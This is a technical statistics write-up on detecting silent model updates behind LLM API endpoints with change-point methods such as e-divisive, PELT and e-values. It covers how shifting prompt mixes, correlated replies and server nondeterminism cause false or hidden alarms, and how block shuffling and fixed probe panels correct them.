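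Groups should contain equal numbers of replies. An average of 20 weekend replies varies more than an average of 200 weekday replies, so a lasting fall in traffic could look like an increase in spread. Grouping every 50 successive replies avoids this, although the groups then cover unequal stretches of time. After finding a change in the grouped data, the analyst can rerun the search on the individual replies around it to narrow the date. The second search is not independent evidence of an update, because it uses the same replies.

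### E-divisive in software testing

Companies that test the speed of their own software have used e-divisive in practice the longest. They run the same tests on successive versions to find the one that made the program slower. As with a probe, the input stays fixed and the results are noisy.

MongoDB's earlier system raised an alarm when a result differed by more than 10% from the previous run, the run a week before or the last stable release. In five months it opened 2,393 tickets, which staff reduced to 160, and only 24 of those were useful. Daly and colleagues then switched to e-divisive. Over three months in 2019 it reported 12,321 change points, but these came from only 178 versions of the code because many tests had changed at the same moment. Staff had a ticket for 126 of the 178. Counting one alarm per version, about 29% of the alarms were therefore not useful, compared with 99% before.

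These figures reflect what the staff judged worth following up, and they provide little information about missed changes. In a trial before the launch, e-divisive found every slowdown that already had a ticket. The team also inspected ten change points that had no ticket. Two were real, four were noise and four were unclear, so the false alarm rate in that group was between 40% and 80%.

MongoDB's version often missed slowdowns that developers fixed within days. As Daly and colleagues describe it, the program compares everything before a split with everything after it, without the movable end point $\kappa$ that Matteson and James introduced for this kind of pattern. This omission may explain some of the misses.

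Engineers at the database company DataStax built the tool Hunter on MongoDB's code and changed it in four ways:

- They replaced the permutation test with Student's t-test, which compares two averages, because shuffling was slow and gave different answers from run to run.
- They divided the series into overlapping windows. As a series grew, short-lived slowdowns that the program had already reported would disappear from its results.
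- They let the program keep splitting at a looser significance level, then removed the boundaries that failed the stricter one. A failed candidate no longer ended the search.
- They added an option to discard changes below a set size, such as 5%, which developers could not reproduce.

In a 15-month series, the permutation version found a slowdown and its reversal in 15 of 30 runs, while the t-test version found them every time. But the t-test detects only changes in the mean, and it assumes the date of the change was known in advance, although the program searched for it. In a long record of independent observations with no change, the largest t-statistic over the middle 70% of splits passes the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time.

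DataStax gave Hunter's code to the Apache Software Foundation in 2024, and it is now Apache Otava. On five series from MongoDB, Hunter detected 12 to 18 changes, while the permutation version usually detected 3 to 9. Fleming and colleagues concede that whether all of Hunter's changes are meaningful is subjective. In Ingo's test on a series of 365 results, raising the significance level from 0.001 to 0.2 increased the number of detected changes from 6 to 47.

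A development team can accept this because it can rerun an old version of its program to check an alarm. Someone outside a provider usually cannot query last month's model, so they are better off keeping the permutation test.

Unstable equipment caused more trouble than any setting. One DataStax team got about three alarms a month, all false, from tests on hardware whose typical response time varied by 10% in either direction. The false alarms stopped after the team moved the tests to a public cloud.

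### Other ways to segment a log

Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on sequences of single numbers with three changes in mean and variance. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Observations | PELT | e-cp3o | ks-cp3o | E-divisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 78 | 119 |
| 6,000 | 0.3 | 28 | 4,951 | 1,842 |

PELT finds the segmentation that minimises

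$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{cost} \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{number of changes}),$$

where the cost measures how badly a simple model, such as a normal distribution with a constant mean, fits each segment. The penalty $\lambda$ decides the number of changes, and the user has to set it. If it is too low, PELT splits the noise, and if it is too high, PELT merges real segments. PELT is the better choice for a very long log that the analyst has reduced to one number per reply, such as its length, when the likely change is in the mean or variance.

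The agglomerative version of e-divisive merges segments instead of splitting them. The user first divides the log into many short segments, for example one per day, and the program then repeatedly merges neighbours. At each stage it adds up $\hat Q$ over all pairs of neighbouring segments, and it keeps the stage with the highest total. In an example by James and Matteson with two real changes in 750 observations, this rule gave seven changes. When they subtracted 1 from the total for each change, it gave two.

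This version needs no shuffles, and its running time does not depend on the number of changes. It suits a long log that has natural blocks to start from and that the analyst knows contains a change. Because it assumes at least one change, it cannot show whether an update happened.

E-cp3o also uses energy distance but saves time by leaving out most of the distances between observations far from a candidate split. The user sets a maximum number of changes, $K$, and the program finds a good segmentation for each number from 1 to $K$. It then plots the quality of fit against the number of changes and picks the point where the curve bends. E-cp3o too always reports at least one change. In shorter sequences with changes in mean and variance, it missed some changes, but the ones it reported were among the most accurately placed. It is a good way to get candidate dates from several thousand multivariate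 observations.

Ks-cp3o chooses the number of changes in the same way but measures differences with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. It is slow and handles only one number per reply. It copes well with extreme values because the statistic depends only on the order of the values. In the simulation with extremely heavy tails, it found the correct number of changes in every sequence of 1,600 observations or more.

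Kernel change point detection replaces PELT's simple model with a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two observations. The cost of a segment with $n$ observations is

$$\sum_i k(z_i,z_i) - \frac1n\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j),$$

which is small if the observations resemble each other. With a kernel built from the distances in e-divisive, splitting a segment lowers the cost by half of $\hat Q$, apart from a difference in how the two methods average distances within a sample. The main difference lies in the search. The kernel method considers all the changes together and uses a penalty to choose their number, up to a maximum set by the user.

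It can therefore be better at separating updates that come close together, and it detected subtle changes in correlation that e-divisive missed. But in Matteson and James's simulations it found none of those changes in sequences of 300 observations and took about three times as long as e-divisive. It is worth using if the analyst can tune the penalty on a stretch of log without updates. The James and Matteson software now includes both cp3o methods and a kernel method.

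*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods on test results from MongoDB, Oracle and SAP in which 14 experts had marked the changes by eye. Each method's score combines the share of its reported changes that the experts also marked with the share of the experts' changes that it found. A perfect score is 1.

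| Method | Default settings | Best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| Energy methods in James and Matteson's software | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MongoDB's version of e-divisive | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Kernel change point detection | 0.05 | 0.86 |

With default settings, the kernel method marked most points as changes. The right-hand column shows upper limits, because the researchers picked the settings that agreed best with the experts. Ordinary binary segmentation, which repeatedly splits a series where doing so most improves the fit of a simple statistical model, performed best overall. Each series held one number per version, so the comparison is weak evidence about embeddings or other multivariate data.

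Hunter's developers reported scores of at most 0.25 for PELT, against 0.26 to 0.93 for Hunter. That gap may be largely due to PELT's penalty setting, since Costa and colleagues later found PELT close to the best method on Oracle's data.

### Continual checking with e-values

All these methods analyse a finished log. MongoDB reruns e-divisive after every set of tests, and the detected change points sometimes move or vanish as new results come in. Each rerun also adds another chance of a false alarm. A monitor that tests independent hourly batches at the 5% level has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within a day.

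E-values keep this risk under control. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. If this holds for each new batch whatever the earlier batches looked like, the monitor can multiply the e-values into a running product $M_n = e_1e_2\cdots e_n$. Ville's inequality then says that, without a change,

$$P\big(M_n \ge 1/a \text{ for some } n\big) \le a .$$

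A monitor that raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $e = 1/(2\sqrt p)$. A p-value of 0.05 gives 2.24, so four such batches in a row bring the product to 25 and set off the alarm. This makes detection slower, because a single batch would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to set off the alarm alone. Quiet periods add to the delay, because the product typically shrinks by about 18% with each unchanged batch. After 100 unchanged batches, it takes about 14 batches with a p-value of 0.01 to set off the alarm, compared with two at the start. Restarting the product from time to time helps, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

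The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues uses e-values but compares every batch with the same baseline. If that baseline is unusual, all the later p-values tend to be too low, and the product of the e-values can average more than 1 even though nothing has changed. Comparing each new batch with all the earlier ones pooled avoids this problem, because the p-values are then independent as long as the replies are exchangeable.

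An analyst can use e-values, which suit live monitoring, together with e-divisive, which suits a finished log. After an e-value alarm, the analyst can run e-divisive on the stored replies to estimate when the change began. The p-value from e-divisive will be too small, because the analyst ran the test only after the same replies had triggered the alarm.

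## When the prompts change over time

The replies in a log follow $R_t(y)=\sum_x Q_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)$, where $Q_t$ is the prompt mix and $P_t$ is the model's distribution of replies. An analyst who gives e-divisive only the replies is testing whether $R_t$ stays constant. Suppose the model stays the same while the prompt mix moves from $Q$ to $Q'$. The distribution of replies then changes by

$$R'(y)-R(y)=\sum_x \big(Q'(x)-Q(x)\big)\,P(y\mid x).$$

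This is zero only if the prompts that became more common get the same overall distribution of replies as the prompts that became rarer. Otherwise, e-divisive will report a change once the log is long enough.

### A false alarm from an unchanged model

Suppose an endpoint answers every coding prompt with a block of code and every chat prompt with plain prose. The analyst records only the kind of reply, as (1, 0) or (0, 1). Coding prompts make up half of the first 1,000 queries and 70% of the next 1,000. The energy distance between the two sets of replies is

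$$\mathcal{E}=\sqrt2\,(0.2^2+0.2^2)\approx 0.11,$$

and the scaling factor is 500, so the expected score is about 57, with a standard deviation of about 12. The threshold for two possible answers is only somewhat above 5, so a false alarm is practically certain. If the date of the shift were known, about 90 replies on each side would be enough to set off the alarm four times out of five.

The permutation test has worked correctly here, because the distribution of replies did change. The mistake would be to conclude that the model changed.

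Real replies to coding and chat prompts overlap more than in the example. By the mixture formula, the energy distance is $0.2^2$ times the distance between the two kinds of reply. If that distance were a tenth as large as in the example, the expected score would be 5.7 with 1,000 replies on each side, but 57 with 10,000. Collecting more data therefore makes the false alarm more likely.

The mix of prompts changes all the time. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) mentions applications that different age groups use at different times of the week, and search engines that receive a surge of similar queries after a news story. The paper notes that a common response is to make the detector less sensitive, but the detector then also misses the changes that matter.

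### How a shift in prompts can hide an update

A shift in the prompt mix can also cancel out the effect of a real update. Suppose 70% of replies to coding prompts contain a code block, replies to chat prompts never do, and an update lowers the coding figure to 50%. If the share of coding prompts rises from 50% to 70% on the same day, the share of all replies with a code block is $0.5\times0.7=0.35$ before the update and $0.7\times0.5=0.35$ after it. The energy distance is zero, so collecting more replies would not reveal the update. Among the coding prompts alone, with 500 replies before the update and 700 after it, the expected score is 33.

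Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation can be enough to hide an update. If the update lowers the share to 55% instead, the expected score for all 2,000 replies is 1.7, which is too low to detect. With a constant prompt mix, the expected score would be about 8.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017), a paper on finding the causes of a variable in time-ordered data, includes an example in which changes in the inputs can't be detected in the output. A change point method that uses only the output can fail in such a case.

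### A fixed panel of probes

The most reliable remedy is to send the same set of test prompts at regular intervals, for example once an hour. Chauvin and colleagues found that single-token prompts work almost as well as longer ones for detecting changes, so the set can be cheap to run. However, a provider that recognises the test prompts could treat them differently from other queries.

Let the panel have $K$ prompts, and let $Z_t^{(k)}$ be the vector for the reply to prompt $k$ in round $t$. The analyst can define the distance between rounds $s$ and $t$ as

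$$D(s,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|Z_s^{(k)}-Z_t^{(k)}\big| .$$

In e-divisive, $D$ can take the place of the usual Euclidean distance, with each round as one observation. Let $F_k$ and $G_k$ be the distributions of replies to prompt $k$ before and after a change. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the energy distance computed from $D$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{E}(F_k,G_k).$$

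No term can be negative, and a term is zero only if the replies to that prompt have the same distribution before and after. A change in the replies to any one prompt therefore makes the total positive, and changes in the replies to different prompts cannot cancel out. The mixture formula holds for each term and therefore for the sum, as does the argument that the best split falls on a real change.

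Zhu and Shao state the same identity for a distance that sums the differences between individual components. Leshin and colleagues' monitor, which uses such a sum, compared several providers of Kimi-K2 in November 2025. Almost every new batch from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, showed no changes. All the providers received the same prompts, so the prompts cannot explain the difference.

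The summed distance cannot detect changes that affect only how the replies to different prompts vary together. Suppose two probes each get "yes" half the time. At first their answers are independent, but after a change they always match, perhaps because the provider now sends each whole round to one of two servers instead of choosing a server for every request. Each probe still gets "yes" half the time, and the average of $D$ is $\sqrt2$ within the old rounds, within the new rounds and between the two, so $\mathcal{E}_D$ is zero. This matters little to most users, because the replies to any single query have the same distribution as before.

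An analyst who does want to detect such changes can use the square root of $D$. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* builds such a distance from groups of components. It detects any difference between two distributions when there are few dimensions, and differences within each group when there are very many. *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) uses a version with overlapping groups to detect change points.

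For one-token replies, the standard software can do both. If an analyst joins the one-hot vectors of a round end to end, the distance between two rounds that differ on $h$ prompts is $\sqrt{2h}$. Setting $\alpha=2$ squares this to $2h$, which equals the summed distance up to a constant factor. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps the square root and gives an energy distance of about 0.21 in the example with two probes.

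A change that affects only one prompt is harder to detect in a large panel. With 25 independent and equally noisy probes, the threshold is four to five times as high as with one, so detection takes four to five times as many rounds.

The shuffles should move whole rounds, because shuffling each prompt's replies separately, as that monitor does, assumes that replies to different prompts are independent. Replies in the same round may be related if all the requests went through the same busy server, and moving the round as a unit preserves that relationship.

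### Grouping ordinary traffic

An analyst who has only ordinary traffic can sort the prompts into types and shuffle replies only among prompts of the same type. Every prompt keeps its date, so every shuffled log has the same prompt mix over time as the real one. In the first example, each shuffled log also moves from 50% to 70% coding prompts and gets exactly the same score as the real log. The p-value is therefore 1, so the test no longer raises a false alarm.

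This makes the test fair, but the highest score still falls where the prompt mix changed. To find changes in the model, the analyst should also compute the score within each type and add up the results:

$$\hat Q_{\text{types}}=\sum_g \frac{m_g n_g}{m_g+n_g}\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}_g ,$$

where $m_g$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of replies of type $g$ on the two sides of the split. This score is zero in the false alarm example. When the update and the shift in prompts cancelled out, its expected value is the 33 from the coding prompts. After e-divisive accepts a change point, the next round of shuffles must stay within both a type and a segment.

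The standard software cannot compute this sum, but an analyst can approximate it by sampling. Drawing 20 coding prompts and 20 chat prompts at random from each day, with their replies, keeps the mix of prompts constant. The analyst then averages the reply vectors by type within each day, which gives a panel with two entries to which the summed distance applies. This method leaves most of the log unused.

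The mix of prompts can still change within a type. If Python questions rise from 50% to 70% of coding prompts and get different replies from other coding prompts, the original problem returns on a smaller scale. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) analyses shuffling within groups. The test is exact if all the prompts in a group are identical, as when customers click a button that sends "Where is my order?". Similarly, Gao and colleagues' statistic compares two replies only if they answer the same prompt.

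Prompts that people write themselves rarely repeat. Detecting an update then requires testing whether two sets of replies differ by more than their prompts can explain, which statisticians call conditional two-sample testing. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions if the prompts vary continuously. Any test that keeps the false alarm rate at 5% for every possible unchanged model has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular update. When every prompt is unique, an unchanged model whose replies depend on tiny differences between prompts could always have produced the whole log. Kim and colleagues show that the difficulty comes from the lack of repeats, so it also affects discrete prompts that almost never recur.

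The usual solution is to assume that similar prompts get similar replies. How well this assumption holds for a language model depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Adding "Answer in French" to a long question may barely move its embedding, but it changes the whole reply.

Under this assumption, smaller groups prevent false alarms better but make real updates harder to detect. Kim and colleagues find that a longer log needs finer groups, because more data also makes small differences within a group detectable. If the groups are too coarse, the false alarm rate can approach 100%. They set the number of groups at about $n^{2/5}$ for $n$ queries, or 40 groups for 10,000 queries. They also suggest using two levels of grouping, for example by shuffling replies only among Python questions but computing the score over all coding questions.

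In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) allow the analyst to form the groups after looking at the prompts, but not at the dates or replies. Even with groups of two, the test loses only a limited amount of power if the distributions vary smoothly with the prompt. For example, an analyst who suspects that an update on a known date made replies longer could pair each prompt with a similar one and predict that the later reply is longer in each pair that straddles the date. Without an update, each prediction has an even chance of being correct, so 62 correct predictions in 100 such pairs give a p-value of about 0.01.

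### Reweighting by the ratio of prompt densities

Another approach uses all the replies but gives them different weights. For a suspected date, let

$$r(x)=\frac{Q_{\text{before}}(x)}{Q_{\text{after}}(x)} .$$

Weighting each later reply by $r(x)$ restores the earlier prompt mix. In the first example, the weight is $0.5/0.7=0.71$ for a coding prompt and $0.5/0.3=1.67$ for a chat prompt. If $X$ is a reply from before the date and $Y$ is a reply from after it to prompt $x$, with $Y'$ a reply to prompt $x'$, the weighted energy distance is

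$$2E\big[r(x)\,|X-Y|\big]-E|X-X'|-E\big[r(x)\,r(x')\,|Y-Y'|\big],$$

which is zero if the model has not changed.

Uneven weights make the sample less informative. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$, is a common measure of this. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 later replies when half of the original prompts were coding prompts.

| Later share of coding prompts | Weight of a coding reply | Weight of a chat reply | Effective number of replies |
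|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 840 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, use the ratio to weight the shuffling instead, to avoid the loss of effective sample size from resampling one set of data to match the other. Their test shuffles whole queries, keeping each prompt with its reply, and draws each arrangement with probability proportional to the product of $Q_{\text{after}}(x)/Q_{\text{before}}(x)$ over the queries it places after the date. In the example, each coding query contributes a factor of 1.4 and each chat query a factor of 0.6, so most arrangements drawn have about 70% coding queries in the later half. The test is exact if the ratio is known, and becomes the ordinary permutation test if the ratio is constant.

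The analyst has to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to predict whether a prompt came before or after the date. With equal numbers of queries on each side, a classifier that gives coding prompts a 58% chance of coming after the date implies a ratio of $0.58/0.42$, or about 1.4, for those prompts. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the ratio on one part of the data and running the test on the rest. They also warn that very large ratios can make the result unstable. Capping the ratios helps, but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

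Errors in the ratio can cause false alarms. The test in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) ranks later replies among earlier ones by a score and weights the earlier replies by the ratio. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) shows that a poor estimate of the ratio makes this test invalid, but a poor score does not. The paper's corrected version of the test tolerates larger errors in the ratio.

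These tests compare the periods before and after a given date. *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests for a change at an unknown date. The method keeps each prompt with its reply and gives the pair a new date, drawn at random from the estimated distribution of dates for prompts of that kind. It then repeats the search over all dates, as e-divisive does after each shuffle, so the p-value accounts for the search. The paper's score compares predictive models fitted before and after each date, but the method works with any score, including one based on energy distance. Extra prompts without replies can help estimate when each kind of prompt tends to occur, which is useful if a company kept all its prompts but only some of the replies.

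### Conditional energy distance

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, define an energy distance for each prompt. If $E_x$ is the average over replies to prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=2E_x|X-Y|-E_x|X-X'|-E_x|Y-Y'| .$$

They combine these distances into one number by integrating over the prompts,

$$\mathcal{I}=\int \mathcal{E}(x)\,\big(q_1(x)\,q_2(x)\big)^2\,dx,$$

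where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the densities of the prompts in the two periods. Prompts that occur in only one period get a weight of zero. Among the prompts that occur in both, $\mathcal{I}$ is zero only if the model's replies have not changed.

Since a prompt rarely occurs twice, the estimate also uses replies to nearby prompts, with more weight on closer ones. Yan and Zhang find that the bias from this smoothing is no longer negligible when the prompt vector has four or more dimensions. They calculate p-values by giving each prompt a new reply, drawn at random from the replies to similar prompts in both periods.

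The computing time for conditional energy distance grows with the fourth power of the number of replies. For 2,000 replies, it takes on the order of 16 trillion operations, compared with 4 million for ordinary energy distance. E-divisive would have to repeat the calculation for every split and every shuffle, so conditional energy distance is suited to checking a single suspected date when two or three numbers, such as prompt length, are enough to describe how the prompts differ.

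### Segmenting the prompts as a control

A simple check is to run e-divisive on the prompts too. If the replies change on June 10 and the prompts show no change for weeks on either side, a shift in the prompt mix is a less likely explanation. In the first example, the prompts would show a change on the same date and with the same score as the replies, which would be a reason not to attribute the change to a model update.

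This check depends on how the analyst represents the prompts. If a developer adds "Be brief" to every prompt, embeddings that mainly reflect the topic may show no change, even though the replies become shorter. A shift in the prompts can also be too small to detect and still visibly change the replies.

When both series change together, the update may have changed the prompts, because people react to a model's answers. If the new version explains itself poorly, users will send more follow-up questions. In a chat, later prompts also include the model's earlier replies. Grouping or reweighting by such prompts could remove part of the update's real effect. Restricting the analysis to the first message of each conversation avoids most of this problem until users change their habits.

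The log must also include everything the model received. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (2024) notes that the relationship between recorded inputs and an output can change even when the causal mechanism stays the same. For example, if an application adds a customer's order history to each prompt but logs only the customer's question, a change in outputs caused by longer order histories could look like a model update.

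### Replaying the prompts through a fixed model

An analyst can also send the logged prompts to an open-weight model and keep that model and its software unchanged. If this reference model's replies change on the same date as the endpoint's, the prompts probably account for at least part of the endpoint's change. This shows more directly than examining the prompts whether a shift in the prompt mix affects replies, but it assumes that the two models respond to the shift in similar ways.

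Comparing the two models' replies to the same prompt removes much of the effect of a changing mix of prompts. Suppose the endpoint's replies average 400 words for coding prompts and 100 for chat, while the reference model's average 380 and 90. When the share of coding prompts rises from 50% to 70%, the endpoint's average reply grows from 250 words to 310, but the average difference between the two models grows only from 15 words to 17. That 2-word change would still be detectable in a long enough log, so the comparison weakens the false signal without eliminating it.

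If the endpoint is supposed to serve the reference model itself, an analyst can remove the effect of the prompt mix. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply from the endpoint for each prompt and many from a local copy of the model. It scores each reply by where its tokens fall in the local model's list of likely tokens, then ranks the endpoint's reply among the local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely for any prompt, so a change in the prompt mix doesn't affect the distribution of ranks. An analyst could then run e-divisive on the ranks.

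According to *DiFR* (2025), which reviews ways to verify what a provider is serving, this test typically uses 100 local replies per prompt, so replaying 1,000 logged prompts would take 100,000. A closed model such as Claude or GPT has no local copy to compare with, so the ranks would depend on the prompts again.

### When the prompts do not overlap

All the methods for ordinary traffic need similar prompts from before and after the suspected date. Hu and Lei point out that if a prompt occurs in only one period, any assumption about how the model would have answered it in the other is consistent with the data. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore test only for changes on the kinds of input that occur in the new data.

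Describing the prompts in more detail makes the problem worse. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more characteristics of each patient makes it more plausible that a treatment study accounts for every relevant difference, but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment. Similarly, a detailed description of a prompt in a query log can reveal when the prompt was sent.

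Many methods require the probability that a given prompt comes from the later period to stay between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, with $\eta$ above zero. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that this requirement becomes more restrictive as the number of dimensions grows. Even in one dimension, two normal distributions meet it only if they are identical.

The effective sample size shows how quickly the overlap can vanish. Suppose a prompt vector has $p$ independent, normally distributed components, and the mean of each moves by 0.1 standard deviations. Weighting the later replies by the exact density ratio then multiplies their effective sample size by $e^{-0.01p}$. For 1,000 replies, the effective sample size is about 905 with 10 components, 368 with 100, and less than 7 with 500. An analyst who uses a full embedding to correct for the prompts may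 have almost nothing left to compare, so it is better to choose a few features that are likely to affect the replies.

If all the prompts change on the day of an update, an analyst cannot tell from the log which change affected the replies. Suppose a company uses an endpoint only for coding until June 10 and only for customer service after that. However many replies the log contains, it could be exactly the same whether the model was updated on June 10 or an unchanged model handles the two tasks differently. This can easily happen when a developer rewrites an application's standing instructions, because every prompt then changes at once. For comparison, the developer can send one sample of prompts under the old instructions and another under the new ones for a few weeks before and after the switch.

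## Correlated replies, server noise and gradual roll-outs

Even with identical prompts, e-divisive can report updates that never happened. Its permutation test assumes that the replies are exchangeable when nothing changes, but replies sent close together often resemble each other. Matteson and James warn that their procedure is "not suitable for blockwise stationary observations", meaning sequences in which each segment has a stable distribution but an observation may depend on its neighbours. They add that the permutations would have to account for this dependence.

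### Why correlation produces false change points

Suppose reply lengths come in runs, with long replies tending to follow long ones. The average of 100 consecutive replies then varies more than the average of 100 independent replies, because it covers only a few runs. Shuffling breaks up the runs, so averages vary less in the shuffled logs than in the real log. The best split in the real log therefore tends to beat the best splits in the shuffled logs, even when the model has not changed.

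Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one observation and $\rho_k$ the correlation between observations $k$ places apart. For large $n$, the variance of an average of $n$ observations is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k\Big),$$

while shuffling leaves only about $\sigma^2/n$. If each observation equals $\rho$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, the bracket is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 1.22 for $\rho=0.1$ and 5.67 for $\rho=0.7$. A 5% test that compares the averages before and after a known date would then raise a false alarm about 8% of the time at 0.1 and 41% of the time at 0.7.

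Searching for the date of a change makes this worse. McGonigle and Cho (2023), in *Nonparametric data segmentation in multivariate time series via joint characteristic functions*, simulated records of 1,000 observations with no change. The table shows how often each method falsely reported one. E-divisive and McGonigle and Cho's method both ran at the 10% significance level, while the kernel method used a penalty.

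| Simulated record | E-divisive | Kernel method | McGonigle and Cho's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | 10.9% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Correlation of 0.7 between neighbours | 100% | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| Two dimensions, milder correlation | 63.1% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| No correlation, but large values cluster | 16.7% | 0.5% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the values are uncorrelated, but an extreme value makes the next one more variable. Checking only whether neighbouring values are correlated would miss this dependence.

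Observations on each side of a false split are still correlated, so when e-divisive shuffles them within the new segments, its p-values are again too small and it keeps splitting. McGonigle and Cho simulated series with three real shifts in the mean. E-divisive found exactly three changes in 91.2% of runs when the noise was independent, but at least five in 99.9% of runs when the noise had a correlation of 0.7.

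### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious source of correlation in ordinary traffic is conversations, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. An analyst can keep one reply per conversation, or shuffle whole conversations rather than individual replies.

Replies to probes can also be correlated. Leshin and colleagues list caching, batch sizes, hardware and routing among the factors that can make an unchanged model's behaviour vary. If a provider or gateway stores complete replies for an hour and reuses them for identical prompts, a probe sent every ten minutes gets the same reply six times. Very long runs of identical replies can reveal such caching. For a probe that gets "yes" half the time, the chance that 20 given independent replies all match is about one in 500,000.

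Routing causes trouble only if its effects persist. If the provider picks a server at random for each request, differences between servers widen the distribution of replies but leave the replies exchangeable. But if all of an analyst's requests go to one server for several hours and then to another, the log contains long runs of similar replies.

The effect also depends on what the analyst records. Chauvin and colleagues note that at temperatures above zero, random sampling of tokens far outweighs server noise. Sampled replies to a fixed probe are therefore probably close to independent. Logprobs and replies at temperature zero have no sampling randomness to mask slow fluctuations in the servers.

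### Why temperature zero does not remove server noise

At temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why they often do not. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

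A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The software divides the calculation among the chip's processing units in whatever way is fastest for the batch's size, so a different batch size can change the order of the additions and slightly alter the token scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. An identical batch would give the same results, but a user cannot control the other requests in it.

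Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten software is slower, which is one reason for a provider not to use it. In a test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software finished in 26.

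Recording only the first token would have hidden these differences, but border inputs are especially sensitive to server noise because their top tokens are nearly tied. If the model returns one token more often in large batches, that token's share of the replies will rise and fall with server load. Chauvin and colleagues' theory of border inputs assumes independent replies, so it does not cover these swings.

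Load often follows the time of day. Suppose an unchanged model answers a border input with "yes" 55% of the time during the 12 busiest hours and 45% during the other 12. The energy distance between the two periods is $\sqrt2\,(0.1^2+0.1^2)\approx 0.028$. With one reply an hour, the expected score for neighbouring half-days is 0.17, far too low for e-divisive to detect the difference. With 1,000 replies an hour, the expected score is 170, and e-divisive could report two change points a day.

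A lasting rise in load is harder to deal with. If an endpoint gains many users and its batches stay larger, the distribution of replies changes permanently, even though the provider has not updated anything. E-divisive would correctly report a change point, and adjusting for correlation would not remove it.

### Correcting the test

An analyst can deal with correlation in five steps.

1. **Measure it.** On a stretch with no sign of an update, compare the average distance between neighbouring replies with the average distance between replies several days apart. If neighbours are clearly closer, ordinary shuffling is unsafe. The stretch must not contain an update, because an update also makes neighbours more alike than distant replies.

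2. **Thin or group the log.** At a correlation of 0.7, 1,000 observations determine an average only as precisely as 176 independent ones. Keeping every seventh leaves 143 observations with a correlation of 0.08, so thinning costs much less than it seems to. Averaging uses all the data, but the groups must be large. Averages of 10 neighbours would still have a correlation of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for averages of 50. Daily averages also remove the daily load cycle.

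3. **Shuffle blocks instead of single observations.** If the blocks are longer than the typical run of similar replies, the shuffled logs keep most of the correlation. In a log of hourly probes, blocks of 24 also preserve the daily cycle.

4. **Calibrate on a period believed to be stable.** Cut the period into stretches and run the whole analysis on each. If it reports changes in much more than one stretch in twenty, it is too lenient. Six stretches are too few to check a 5% error rate, and an unnoticed update in the period would make the threshold too strict.

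5. **Compare with a second endpoint.** Send the same probes to both endpoints at the same times and analyse the differences between their replies. Fluctuations that affect both equally then cancel out. The differences contain the noise of both endpoints, so detecting a change in one of them takes about twice as many replies.

*Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (Chen, 2019) describes how to shuffle blocks. The program picks a random starting point and moves everything before it to the end of the record. It then cuts the record into blocks of length $L$ and shuffles them. The random start keeps the block boundaries from always falling in the same places.

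Chen compared ordinary shuffling with shuffling in blocks, using a method that links similar observations in a graph and counts the links that cross a candidate split. Ordinary shuffling gave too many false alarms at a correlation of only 0.1, while blocks of five kept the false alarm rate correct. Using blocks barely reduced power. With independent observations, the test detected a shift in the mean in 77.9% of runs with blocks and 79.1% without.

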